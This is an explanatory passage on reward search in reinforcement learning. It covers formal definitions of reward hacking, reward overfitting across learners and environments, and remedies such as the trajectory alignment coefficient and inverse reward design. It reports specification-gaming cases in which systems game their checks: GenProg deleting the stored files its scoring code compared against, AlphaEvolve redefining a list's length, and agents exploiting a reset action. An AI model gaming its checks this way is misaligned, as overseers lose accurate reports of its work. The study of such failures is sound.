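A thorough search also finds better reward functions for the intended behaviour, so it selects an exploit only if the exploit scores higher than the best intended behaviour. In the cleaning example it easily does, because a robot that cleans as intended can't collect more than 20 units. In chess, no exploit can score higher than winning every game.

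When an exploit scores highest, a larger search is more likely to find it. Suppose one random expression in 1,000 trains the robot to spill. A search that tests 80 independent random expressions has about an 8 per cent chance of including one, while a search that tests 10,000 is almost certain to. An evolutionary search can also reach the full exploit in steps. A robot that spills its bin once scores 40, which makes its reward function more likely to produce offspring than that of a robot that never spills.

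### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its expected total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

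$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from π to π′ then improves one total and worsens the other. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it may neglect the kitchen, but it can never raise its own reward in a way that makes the result worse for the owner. The two reward functions are therefore unhackable. They are hackable if the robot is rewarded only for the attic, because it then gets more reward for cleaning only the attic, which is worth 1 to the owner, than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth 2.

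The reward for two rooms is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it could instead clean a room with some probability. Always cleaning the attic and nothing else earns the robot 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the attic nine times out of ten and the kitchen every time earns the robot only 0.9 but is worth 1.9 to the owner. The two functions are now hackable, because switching from the second policy to the first raises the robot's reward but lowers the value to the owner.

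Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. On the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result also holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

A short argument shows why, for agents that can pick a policy at random at the start of their lives and keep to it. If each policy is plotted as a point, with J₁ on the horizontal axis and J₂ on the vertical, an agent can reach any point on the straight line between two policies by choosing randomly between them with the right odds. The points therefore form a shape without gaps or dents. If the shape has any area, it contains a hackable pair: two points, one further right but lower than the other. A falling line also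 contains such a pair. The remaining possibilities are a rising line, where both functions rank all policies the same way, and a horizontal line, vertical line or single point, where at least one function is constant. Skalse and colleagues needed a more technical proof for policies that choose afresh at each step. The argument above uses only averages, so it also works for a fitness function that depends on an agent's whole history.

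In a two-level search, the agent reward and the task reward will almost always be a hackable pair, as they were in Fish-or-Bait, and this is no cause for concern. Hackability matters more for the fitness function and the intended objective. Unless these rank all possible behaviour in the same order, some change in behaviour raises fitness and makes the outcome worse for the designer, even if the fitness function is nearly right.

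The theorem doesn't show that a search will find such a change, that any reward in the search set would teach the behaviour, that the agent could learn it in one lifetime, or that the harm would be large. Two functions count as hackable even if their only disagreement is a slight one about two policies that no agent would ever learn. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability doesn't show whether the policy an agent learns does good or harm.

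Later work has argued for less strict definitions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a policy should count as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below a set threshold. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which studies errors in an agent's model of its environment, proposes counting a disagreement only if both differences exceed a tolerance ε. In the cleaning example, the disagreement is large by any reasonable standard.

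A real search also compares only finitely many trained agents, one for each reward it tests. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for finite sets of policies, every reward function has an unhackable alternative that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that the theorem needs an extra condition, which excludes sets where the policies differ along only one dimension in how often they visit each state and take each action. So an imperfect fitness function can be safe for the agents in a particular search, but the designer has to choose it before knowing which agents the search will produce.

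### One search, three fitness functions

In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) tested how much the result of a search depends on the fitness function. They used the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. A DQN agent controlled the right-hand paddle and learned from pixels.

The screen is divided into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's paddle. Each candidate reward is a code of three binary digits, one per region, so there are eight possible codes. The agent receives the digit for the region the ball is in. For example, the code 100 gives a reward of 1 while the ball is behind the opponent's paddle, meaning the agent has scored.

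The search began with three random codes. After every additional million training steps, it tested each agent for 100,000 steps on three fitness functions: points won, points lost, and the average time until someone lost the point, which Muszyński and colleagues call cooperation. For each fitness function, the search dropped the worst code and added new ones until it had tried all eight, then kept dropping codes until one remained. The table shows the three winners' scores after eight million steps, with random play for comparison.

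| Fitness function | Winning code | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points won | 100 | 494 | 499 | 100 |
| Points lost | 000 | 0 | 1,382 | 72 |
| Time per point | 110 | 194 | 200 | 253 |
| Random play | – | 58 | 999 | 94 |

The game, the learning algorithm and the possible rewards were the same in all three cases, yet one agent lost every point and another kept the ball in play for more than twice as long as a random player. The search ranked agents only by the fitness function. If a designer had mixed up the two players' scores in that function, the search would have returned the losing agent as its best result.

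The agent that the search selected for winning also shows a gap between fitness and intention, though a smaller one. Its fitness counted the points it won but not the points it lost, and it lost slightly more than it won. At the same stage, a comparison agent with a conventional reward of 1 whenever it scored a point won 528 points and lost 289. A designer who wanted to win matches would have much preferred the comparison agent.

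The names of the goals can also mislead. "Cooperation" here means only that points last a long time, which could also happen between two stubborn competitors. The best code for losing gives no reward at all, so the agent learns nothing. Such an agent loses nearly every point at Pong and gets an excellent score for losing without having learned to lose.

The test was small enough that Muszyński and colleagues could have tried all eight codes without evolution. Some of the choices were also close. For example, after nine million steps, the code 010 produced slightly longer points than 110. The researchers chose the three goals deliberately, so the study confirms that selection depends on fitness alone but can't show how often designers choose the wrong fitness function by accident.

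### What evolution has done with flawed measures

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the researchers who ran them, many because the fitness function was badly chosen. Karl Sims (1994) evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures, using average ground speed over ten simulated seconds as the fitness. Sims hoped for walking or crawling, but evolution at first produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

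Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jump. The first fitness measure was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, which sometimes produced tall towers that didn't move. Krcah then measured how far above the ground the creature's lowest block rose. This produced a creature shaped like a long pole with a few heavy blocks at the top. It tipped over head first and swung its foot into the air, scoring almost ten times as high as before without jumping.

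GenProg repairs faulty software using genetic programming, the method Niekum used to search for reward functions. Its fitness is the number of tests a program passes. When researchers tested whether the output of a sorting program was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output in stored files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that program and to others in the population. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

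Lehman and colleagues explain that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. Random variation is likely to find falling over before walking, because falling takes only a tall body and walking takes coordinated limbs. A weak search is therefore not necessarily safer than a strong one, since it may find the exploit and never reach the intended solution.

These accounts show that such failures happen, but not how often, because the researchers had asked for surprising stories and selected the best from 90 submissions. Most of the stories are also about evolved bodies, programs or designs rather than rewards. In a reward search, the agent also has to learn the exploit, which may rule out some of the more elaborate exploits.

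Language models have not removed the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One user reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new list type and redefined its length. A separate language-model agent checked the set-up for known loopholes before each search. It was effective at finding common ones, but new exploits still often appeared during the search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes similar exploits in which the scoring code used a limited set of checks to approximate a condition, such as a quantity being positive everywhere.

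*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides evidence from reward search. On a benchmark where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75 per cent on the benchmark's own reward, but the two researchers who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the training was at fault, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These scored about as well as the trained policies, so the measure was flawed. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

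A designer who only wants the robot to arrive may not mind an odd way of walking, but would mind a force that would cause severe pain. The researchers expect stronger reward searches to widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. That fits the argument about thorough search, but they present it as an untested hypothesis.

### Is a fitness function easier to get right than a reward?

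Reward search could still lead to fewer mistakes if fitness functions are easier to write correctly than rewards. They probably are, because a fitness function doesn't have to guide the agent's learning. It can be a single number at the end of a lifetime, and in a simulation it can use information that the agent's sensors don't provide. The designer can also leave out hints, such as staying near the centre of the lane.

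The cleaning robot supports this view, at least in simulation. Russell and Norvig observe that floor cleanliness is the right thing to measure, but determining it is harder than weighing the dirt collected. A simulator already records the dirt on every square, so the designer can use the average amount on the floor as the fitness, and reward A will then score better. In a real house, the score might have to come from the robot's own camera, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that a robot rewarded for not seeing any mess might close its eyes.

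However, a fitness function has to guide the outer search. If every agent in the first generation scores zero, the search has no basis for choosing parents. The designer then has the same incentive to add partial credit as someone writing a dense reward. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a search for ways to arrange cylinders so that they touch. A continuous score based on the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful than the obvious score, the number of touching cylinders. Such partial credit can be harmless, but it can also bring back the errors that a simple fitness function was supposed to avoid.

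The simpler form of a fitness function also doesn't help designers notice what they have left out. Krcah's two measures contained no hints about how to jump, and both gave high scores to creatures that didn't jump. A designer who doesn't think about the force on a patient's arm will leave it out of a fitness function as easily as out of a reward function. The advantage of fitness functions is therefore greatest in tasks whose outcome is easy to define and check, such as winning at chess, and much smaller when good behaviour depends on many things that nobody has written down.

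An error in the fitness function can also be harder to notice in an automated search. A designer who writes rewards by hand usually watches each agent before changing the reward, whereas an automated search may test thousands of agents and show the designer only the best one. As a precaution, the designer can record quantities that the fitness function leaves out, such as spilled dirt or contact force, for the best agents in every generation. The designer can also work out before the search how high an agent could score by doing the task as intended. In a room with 20 units of dirt, a fitness of 40 should prompt the designer to stop the search and watch the robot.

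## Searched rewards that fail outside the conditions of the search

A reward can score highly on a correct fitness function and still fail later. The search measures fitness for particular learners, lifetimes, environments and sets of actions, and it keeps the reward that works best in those conditions. The score may be a poor predictor of performance once the designer switches to another learning algorithm, runs the agent for longer, moves it to a new building or gives it a new tool.

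### What it means to overfit a reward

In supervised learning, a model overfits when it does well on its training data and worse than a rival on new data. Booth and colleagues define the same fault for rewards. They call the combination of a learning algorithm, its settings and an environment a learning context. Let D₁ be the contexts that the designer used to choose the reward, and D the wider range in which it has to work. J with a subscript is the average fitness of agents that learn from a reward in those contexts. The reward R₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward R₂ for which

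$$J_{D_1}(R_1) > J_{D_1}(R_2) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{D}(R_1) < J_{D}(R_2).$$

The optimal reward function for D₁ can easily be overfit by this definition. It is at least as good as every other reward in D₁, so it is overfit if any reward it beats there does better across D. Even a flawless search can therefore return an overfit reward. Whether this matters depends on what belongs in D. A manufacturer that will only ever use one algorithm in one model of robot can leave the other algorithms out of D, and a reward that suits only that algorithm is then acceptable.

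### Changing the learner

Booth and colleagues measured how much the best reward depends on the learner, using a version of Hungry-Thirsty with episodes of 200 steps. Each reward had four numbers, each chosen from nine values between −1 and 1. Removing rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water left 5,196 candidates. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each candidate for 2,000 episodes and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. Fitness was the number of steps spent not hungry over all of training, so faster learning raised it.

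One candidate reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 runs, agents with a discount factor (γ) of 0.8 were not hungry for an average of about 94,000 steps, compared with about 13,000 for agents with a discount factor of 0.99. The difference probably comes from exploration. With a constant reward of −1, Q values drift towards −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 when γ is 0.8 and −100 when γ is 0.99. If the values start near zero, they take far longer to settle at −100, and until they do, the agent keeps trying the actions it has tried least.

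The researchers also ranked all 5,196 rewards under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ_b. This measure is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, which means that, ignoring ties, two rewards picked at random would keep their order only about 54 per cent of the time. The other changes to the discount factor or learning rate gave values from 0.04 to 0.12.

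For neural networks, they tested 107 expert-written rewards with four algorithms: PPO, DDQN (a variant of DQN), A2C (a policy-gradient method related to PPO) and ordinary Q-learning. PPO and A2C agreed most, at 0.25. The other five pairs gave values between −0.08 and 0.13.

Some of this disagreement is noise. Each score is an average of ten agents, and even the same learner would not produce the same ranking twice. The researchers picked out one reward because its results differed so much between algorithms. Over ten agents each, it averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference was real but little more than half as large as it first appeared.

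The best reward also changed with the discount factor and the learning algorithm. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward was −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it was not, regardless of thirst, so it was a version of the task reward. With PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task reward itself, which is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. The thirst penalty that helped Q-learning agents in the original, unbroken version of the task gave these learners no advantage.

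These results cast doubt on the practice of scoring each candidate reward at its best learning and exploration rates, as Singh and colleagues did. This favours a reward that does very well at one setting over a reward that does well at all of them. Booth and colleagues point to a related problem in automated design, where a system often searches for a reward first and then tunes the rest of the agent with that reward fixed. If a reward's performance depends on the learner it is paired with, searching for both together may work better.

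### What experts did by hand

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting in the rewards designed by the 30 experts in their grid-world study, who were mostly doctoral students. Each expert had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry-Thirsty, and the designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus. The experts tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse task reward, but 97 per cent of the experts added something to it.

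The researchers then trained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward each participant had tried. They counted a participant as having overfit if, with at least one of these algorithms, a discarded reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps without hunger. By this measure, 15 of the 22 participants they could assess had overfit. One participant had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted another that scored 1,031.

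The figure of 68 per cent is probably too high. The threshold is only 2 per cent of the million steps in a training run, and a participant with three discarded rewards had nine chances to exceed it. The measure also does not account for the algorithm the participant had chosen the reward for. The individual example is more convincing because the difference is so large.

Other participants wrote rewards that no choice of learner could have rescued. Most of the group, 83 per cent, set the numbers by asking how good it was to be in each state, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up. One decided that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger, and wrote this reward:

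| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is never to leave the water, even though the values look reasonable as a list of how pleasant each state is. An agent that stays at the water and drinks gets 0.3 on nearly every step, while an agent that goes to eat has to walk back thirsty at −1 per step. A poor learner might still eat now and then by accident, so a better learning algorithm would make the agent's behaviour worse in this case.

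### Changing the environment or the lifetime

A reward can also be right in one layout and wrong in another. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 had the correct optimal policy when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The layout changed at random with each training run, so a participant who trained only a few agents might never have seen the opposite-corner layout.

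One reward that failed in this way gave 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of the two, and −0.05 when it was both. At the water, the agent gets 0.5 per step. If it goes to the food, it gains an extra 0.5 per meal for about ten meals before thirst returns, or 5 in total. On the walk back, hungry and thirsty, it gets 0.55 less per step than it would at the water. In the 4 × 4 grid that most participants used, the walk takes three steps in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest, so the agent loses 1.65 or 4.95. On a nine-step walk to the food, the agent also has a 61 per cent chance of getting thirsty before it arrives and having to turn back. Eating is therefore worthwhile only in the easiest of these two layouts.

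Some changes to the environment do no harm. Gulčíková's evolved CartPole reward still worked when the pole's length and the strength of gravity changed.

Changing an agent's lifetime can reverse what the reward should encourage. In Fish-or-Bait, the best reward for a life of 20,000 steps penalises fish heavily, so the same reward would still encourage an agent that lived for 50,000 steps to eat worms rather than fish.

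### A new task and a new action

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, November 2026) tested a searched reward on a task that the search had not used, and then with an action that the search had not included. The search only tuned twelve numbers in a fixed formula and did not evolve reward expressions. The formula treats the agent as having four needs: to see a new view, pick up an object, drop an object, and toggle a door or box.

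Each need is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. It may grow a little at each step, and the matching event reduces it. The reward for a step is the fall in the agent's total drive V:

$$r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1}), \qquad V(h)=\sum_{k} w_k h_k^2$$

The search chose a weight w for each need, how much each event relieves it, and how fast it refills. In the reward that Metoyer selected, picking something up has a weight of 0.632 and empties its need completely, so the first pickup gives 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.158. That need never refills, so later pickups give nothing. Dropping and toggling work the same way. Only the need for new views refills, over about 258 steps. PPO agents received this reward on top of the task reward.

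The search used two grid-world tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, where the agent must find a key and unlock a door. Fitness was the average success rate over two million training steps, so a reward scored well if agents learned early. Metoyer compared CMA-ES with random search, using 120 candidates for each. CMA-ES is an evolution strategy that draws lists of numbers from a normal distribution and moves the distribution towards the better ones. Metoyer trained three agents per task with each candidate.

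The three best CMA-ES rewards scored between 0.68 and 0.71, and the three best random ones between 0.51 and 0.61. When Metoyer retested all six with ten new random seeds per task, the CMA-ES rewards fell to between 0.50 and 0.60, below the random ones, which rose to between 0.62 and 0.63. Selecting the highest of 120 noisy scores would explain the fall but not the rise. Metoyer suggests that the new seeds may have differed in difficulty from the old ones.

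Random search may have kept up because few of the choices mattered. Good candidates tended to have positive weights on pickups and toggles, and no refill for either. If only these four choices matter, one random candidate in 16 gets them all right, so a search of 120 would contain about seven or eight such candidates.

Metoyer retested the best reward from each method with 20 more seeds on both tasks and on a third, KeyCorridor, which neither search had used. The comparison included a novelty bonus and a reward of the same form that Metoyer had designed by hand for an earlier study. The table shows the average success rate over training.

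| Added to the task reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Random-search reward | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| CMA-ES reward | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

Both searched rewards helped on the new task, KeyCorridor, and the CMA-ES reward helped more. But only 4 of the 20 agents trained with the CMA-ES reward solved the task reliably, compared with all 20 for the hand-designed reward. For this task, Metoyer had restricted the hand-designed reward to two events, picking up a key and opening the locked door. KeyCorridor has several doors, and Metoyer suggests that the CMA-ES reward gave its only toggle reward for the first door the agent opened, which was often not the locked one. The hand-designed reward's need for opening the door also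 refilled, and the study did not test which of these differences was responsible. Still, in a search on tasks with a single door, a reward that encourages the agent to open a second door would have no advantage.

Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that set all four needs to zero without penalty, and trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward. Their average success rate over training was 0.136, compared with 0.829 without the action and 0.286 for agents that had only the task reward. The drop from 0.829 is clear, but the gap between 0.136 and 0.286 is less certain, because the two groups used different seeds and the numbers of agents that solved the task (4 of 20 with the reset action, 8 of 20 with only the task reward) could differ by chance.

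Late in training, the reset made up 7.9 per cent of the agents' actions, less than the 14.3 per cent expected from random choices among seven actions. Pressing it repeatedly would have gained them little, because the rewards telescope, as in potential-based shaping, and their sum over an episode cannot exceed the drive at the start, which is 0.64. Agents without the reset already collected 0.592 on average, and agents with it collected 0.637.

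The reset made the reward too easy to get. One press gives the agent all of it at once, and pickups, drops and toggles then bring no reward for the rest of the episode, so the agent gets no hint that keys and doors matter. Its choice of actions stayed close to random throughout training, while agents without the reset came to favor particular actions.

In the earlier study, agents with the hand-designed reward and a reset that carried little penalty also stopped solving their task, even though solving it was still the optimal policy. Restricting the search to potential-based rewards might not have prevented this failure, because such rewards guarantee only that the optimal policy stays the same.

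Metoyer searched only over the numbers in one formula, so the results do not show how often evolved expressions fail in this way. This failure requires a reward that keeps its own record of needs. An expression such as (1 − h) − 0.04·t keeps no record, but it depends on a thirst signal. If a new action switched off the thirst sensor without giving the agent a drink, the agent would escape the penalty and still be unable to eat. The extra diagonal moves that Zheng and colleagues gave their agents were harmless because they changed how the agents moved but not what the reward measured.

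A search cannot select against a failure that never happens during the search, whether it is searching over expressions, Python programs, or Metoyer's twelve numbers.

### What repeated revision does to a reward

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested whether a language model that repeatedly revises a reward gets closer to the one a careful designer would have written. It compared four automated methods on ten robot-arm tasks and four MuJoCo tasks. After each of five rounds, it measured the EPIC distance between the best new reward and the benchmark's own reward, which the language model had never seen. EPIC distance ignores differences that come from potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards have the same optimal policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart.

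On the robot-arm tasks, the methods' rewards were at a distance of 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Revision significantly reduced the distance in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and significantly increased it in ten. The distance was also almost uncorrelated with how well the agents did, with correlations of −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.08 on MuJoCo.

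This would happen if revision fitted the reward to the peculiarities of one learning algorithm. It would also happen if many different rewards worked equally well for learning the task, and the best reward for a bounded agent need not resemble the benchmark's reward. The study used only one learning algorithm per benchmark, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would train other algorithms on the first and last rewards from each search and check whether the last reward still gives better results.

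Extra rounds did not reliably improve the agents either. Eureka could write 16 rewards per task. On seven of the ten robot-arm tasks, writing them all at once or over several rounds made no clear difference. On the other three, a single round did worst.

When a language model judges the agents from video, selection depends increasingly on the judge's errors in late rounds, as the agents improve. The judge's ratings of the best policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice as much as its ratings of weaker ones.

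### Searching and testing in more conditions

The obvious remedy is to score each reward with several learners and in environments that differ in structure. Metoyer recommends tasks with several doors or distracting objects, instead of two tasks that involve the same few steps. Computation grows in proportion, so with four learning algorithms instead of one, the illustrative search of 22.5 billion steps in Hungry-Thirsty would need 90 billion. The chosen reward will also usually be a little worse for each learner than one chosen for that learner alone. If complete failure with any one learner would be unacceptable, the designer can rank rewards by their worst score instead of their average.

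Applying the wider test only to a few finalists takes less computation. The designer keeps some environments and at least one learning algorithm out of the search and uses them once, at the end. If the designer picks the best of many finalists on those environments, the environments become part of the search, and the winner's score is too high again. For this reason, Metoyer used one set of seeds to choose the final rewards and another to compare them.

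*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* applied the same kind of check to a search method. The researchers developed their improved version of RDA by trying 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks. That version and a close variant were the top two methods in their comparison, even when the researchers left out all seven tasks used at any point in development. Choices made on a few tasks can therefore carry over to others.

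Designers can also build suspected exploits into the search. If half of Metoyer's DoorKey runs had included the reset, the CMA-ES reward would have averaged about 0.48 on that task, and a reward that scored 0.6 with or without the reset would have beaten it. This works only for exploits that somebody has thought of, but a readable formula makes exploits easier to find. Metoyer predicted the collapse before training any agents with the reset, by calculating that a press at the start of an episode would give a positive reward. A designer can likewise list the inputs of a short evolved expression and check which ones a new action could change.

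### Comparing a reward with human rankings

Another check needs no training. A person watches pairs of recorded histories and says which is better, and the designer works out which has the higher total reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

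P is the number of pairs with the same order in the person's judgement and under the reward, and Q is the number with opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgement. This is Kendall's τ_b again, so 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

The corridor with squares A and B illustrates the check. Suppose an agent starts on A and can leave by the exit, stay on B forever or stay on A forever. A person prefers leaving and is indifferent between the other two. Under the task reward, leaving is worth 0.99 and the others are worth 0, so P = 2 and the score is 1. With the misguided bonus of 0.05 for every step that ends on B, staying on B is worth 5, leaving 1.04 and staying on A 0. Now P = 1, Q = 1 and Y₀ = 1, so the score falls to 0, and the check reveals the faulty bonus before any agent has learned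 to exploit it.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient in continuing tasks, provided that all the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change it either. In their study, 11 practitioners chose between reward functions for the Hungry-Thirsty task. Participants picked one that trained a good agent 41 per cent more often when they could see the coefficient than when they saw only the reward functions.

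A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. All saw which clips an expert had preferred and how much total reward their own weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six participants' final weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the five who did not see it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Agents trained on the simulator's default reward landed on the pad 100 per cent of the time. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants who saw it still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

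The researchers then had a computer adjust the weights to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, and the agents landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time. They used the same method in the racing game Gran Turismo to set the reward's weight for progress along the track, based on comparisons of drives in 19 cars. Agents trained on the new reward averaged 270.7 seconds a lap across all 552 cars in the game, compared with 276.0 with the default reward. The reward therefore worked for cars outside the comparisons, although the track was the same.

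A sparse task reward can agree perfectly with human rankings, with a coefficient of 1, and an agent may still learn nothing from it in its lifetime. A searched reward may earn high fitness because it departs from the designer's preferences, as in Fish-or-Bait. A low coefficient is therefore no reason to reject a reward with high fitness. But it is a warning that the reward may depend on the learner's limits, and could be a bad one for a better learner or over a longer lifetime.

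The coefficient also covers only the histories in the sample. If none of them shows an agent pressing a reset button, the coefficient cannot reflect how much reward the function gives for pressing it. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang, Abate and co-authors, 2024) studies the general problem and proves that a sufficiently low expected error limits how bad the resulting policy can be. In practice, though, a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because training leads the agent to situations that were rare in the data. Designers can reduce this risk by adding histories from newly trained agents to the sample and asking people to rank those too.

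### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) changes how the agent uses the reward it has, whereas the remedies described so far are meant to find a better reward before the agent uses it. The agent treats the reward as evidence about what the designer wants, taking into account the environment the designer wrote it for.

In their model, a history ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on each type of ground, and a reward is a list of weights on those features. The designer has true weights w* but writes down w̃ after considering only a training environment M̃. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there:

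$$P(\tilde w \mid w^{*}, \tilde M) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*}\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\,]\bigr)$$

The average is over the histories of an agent that follows w̃ in M̃, and a larger β means a more competent designer. The agent infers the probable values of w* from w̃. Suppose M̃ contains grass and dirt but no lava. Two versions of w* that differ only in the weight for lava predict the same behaviour in M̃, so they explain w̃ equally well. The agent therefore stays as uncertain about the lava weight as it was before, even if w̃ sets that weight to zero.

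To plan cautiously, the agent then samples plausible weights and scores each step of a possible route by the lowest reward that any of them gives. Some of the weights might give lava a very low reward, so the agent goes around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a literal agent and a cautious one in a grid world where lava appeared only after the designer had written the reward. The literal agent took the reward at face value and drove through the lava if that was the shortest way. The cautious agent reliably avoided the lava when each type of ground had its own feature, and still avoided it when given only raw sensor readings, with no feature for lava. Both agents did worse when a classifier trained on the known types of ground had already labelled every square. The literal agent did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious agent did worse because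 the designer's reward was no longer a weighted sum of the sensor readings, which made the inference harder.

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The researchers expected that asking the designer about uncertain cases would work better than avoiding them all. The method also has to solve a planning problem many times, and the researchers used only rewards that are weighted sums of features.

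Booth and colleagues describe later work in this direction. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) also infer the true reward from rewards that designers have written. He and Dragan (2021) search for environments in which the current reward leads to the wrong behaviour, so that the designer can correct the reward. This second approach would suit evolved rewards well, since an automated search could find such environments for each finalist and add them to the next search.

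Inverse reward design needs one change to interpret a searched reward, because it assumes the agent is nearly optimal for the reward it receives, while a reward search picks rewards that compensate for a learner's weaknesses. The published model would infer from the Fish-or-Bait reward for short-lived agents that the designer dislikes fish. Inferring the right objective would require replacing the near-optimal agent in the model with the bounded learner from the search, given its actual lifetime, and therefore training an agent for every reward considered.
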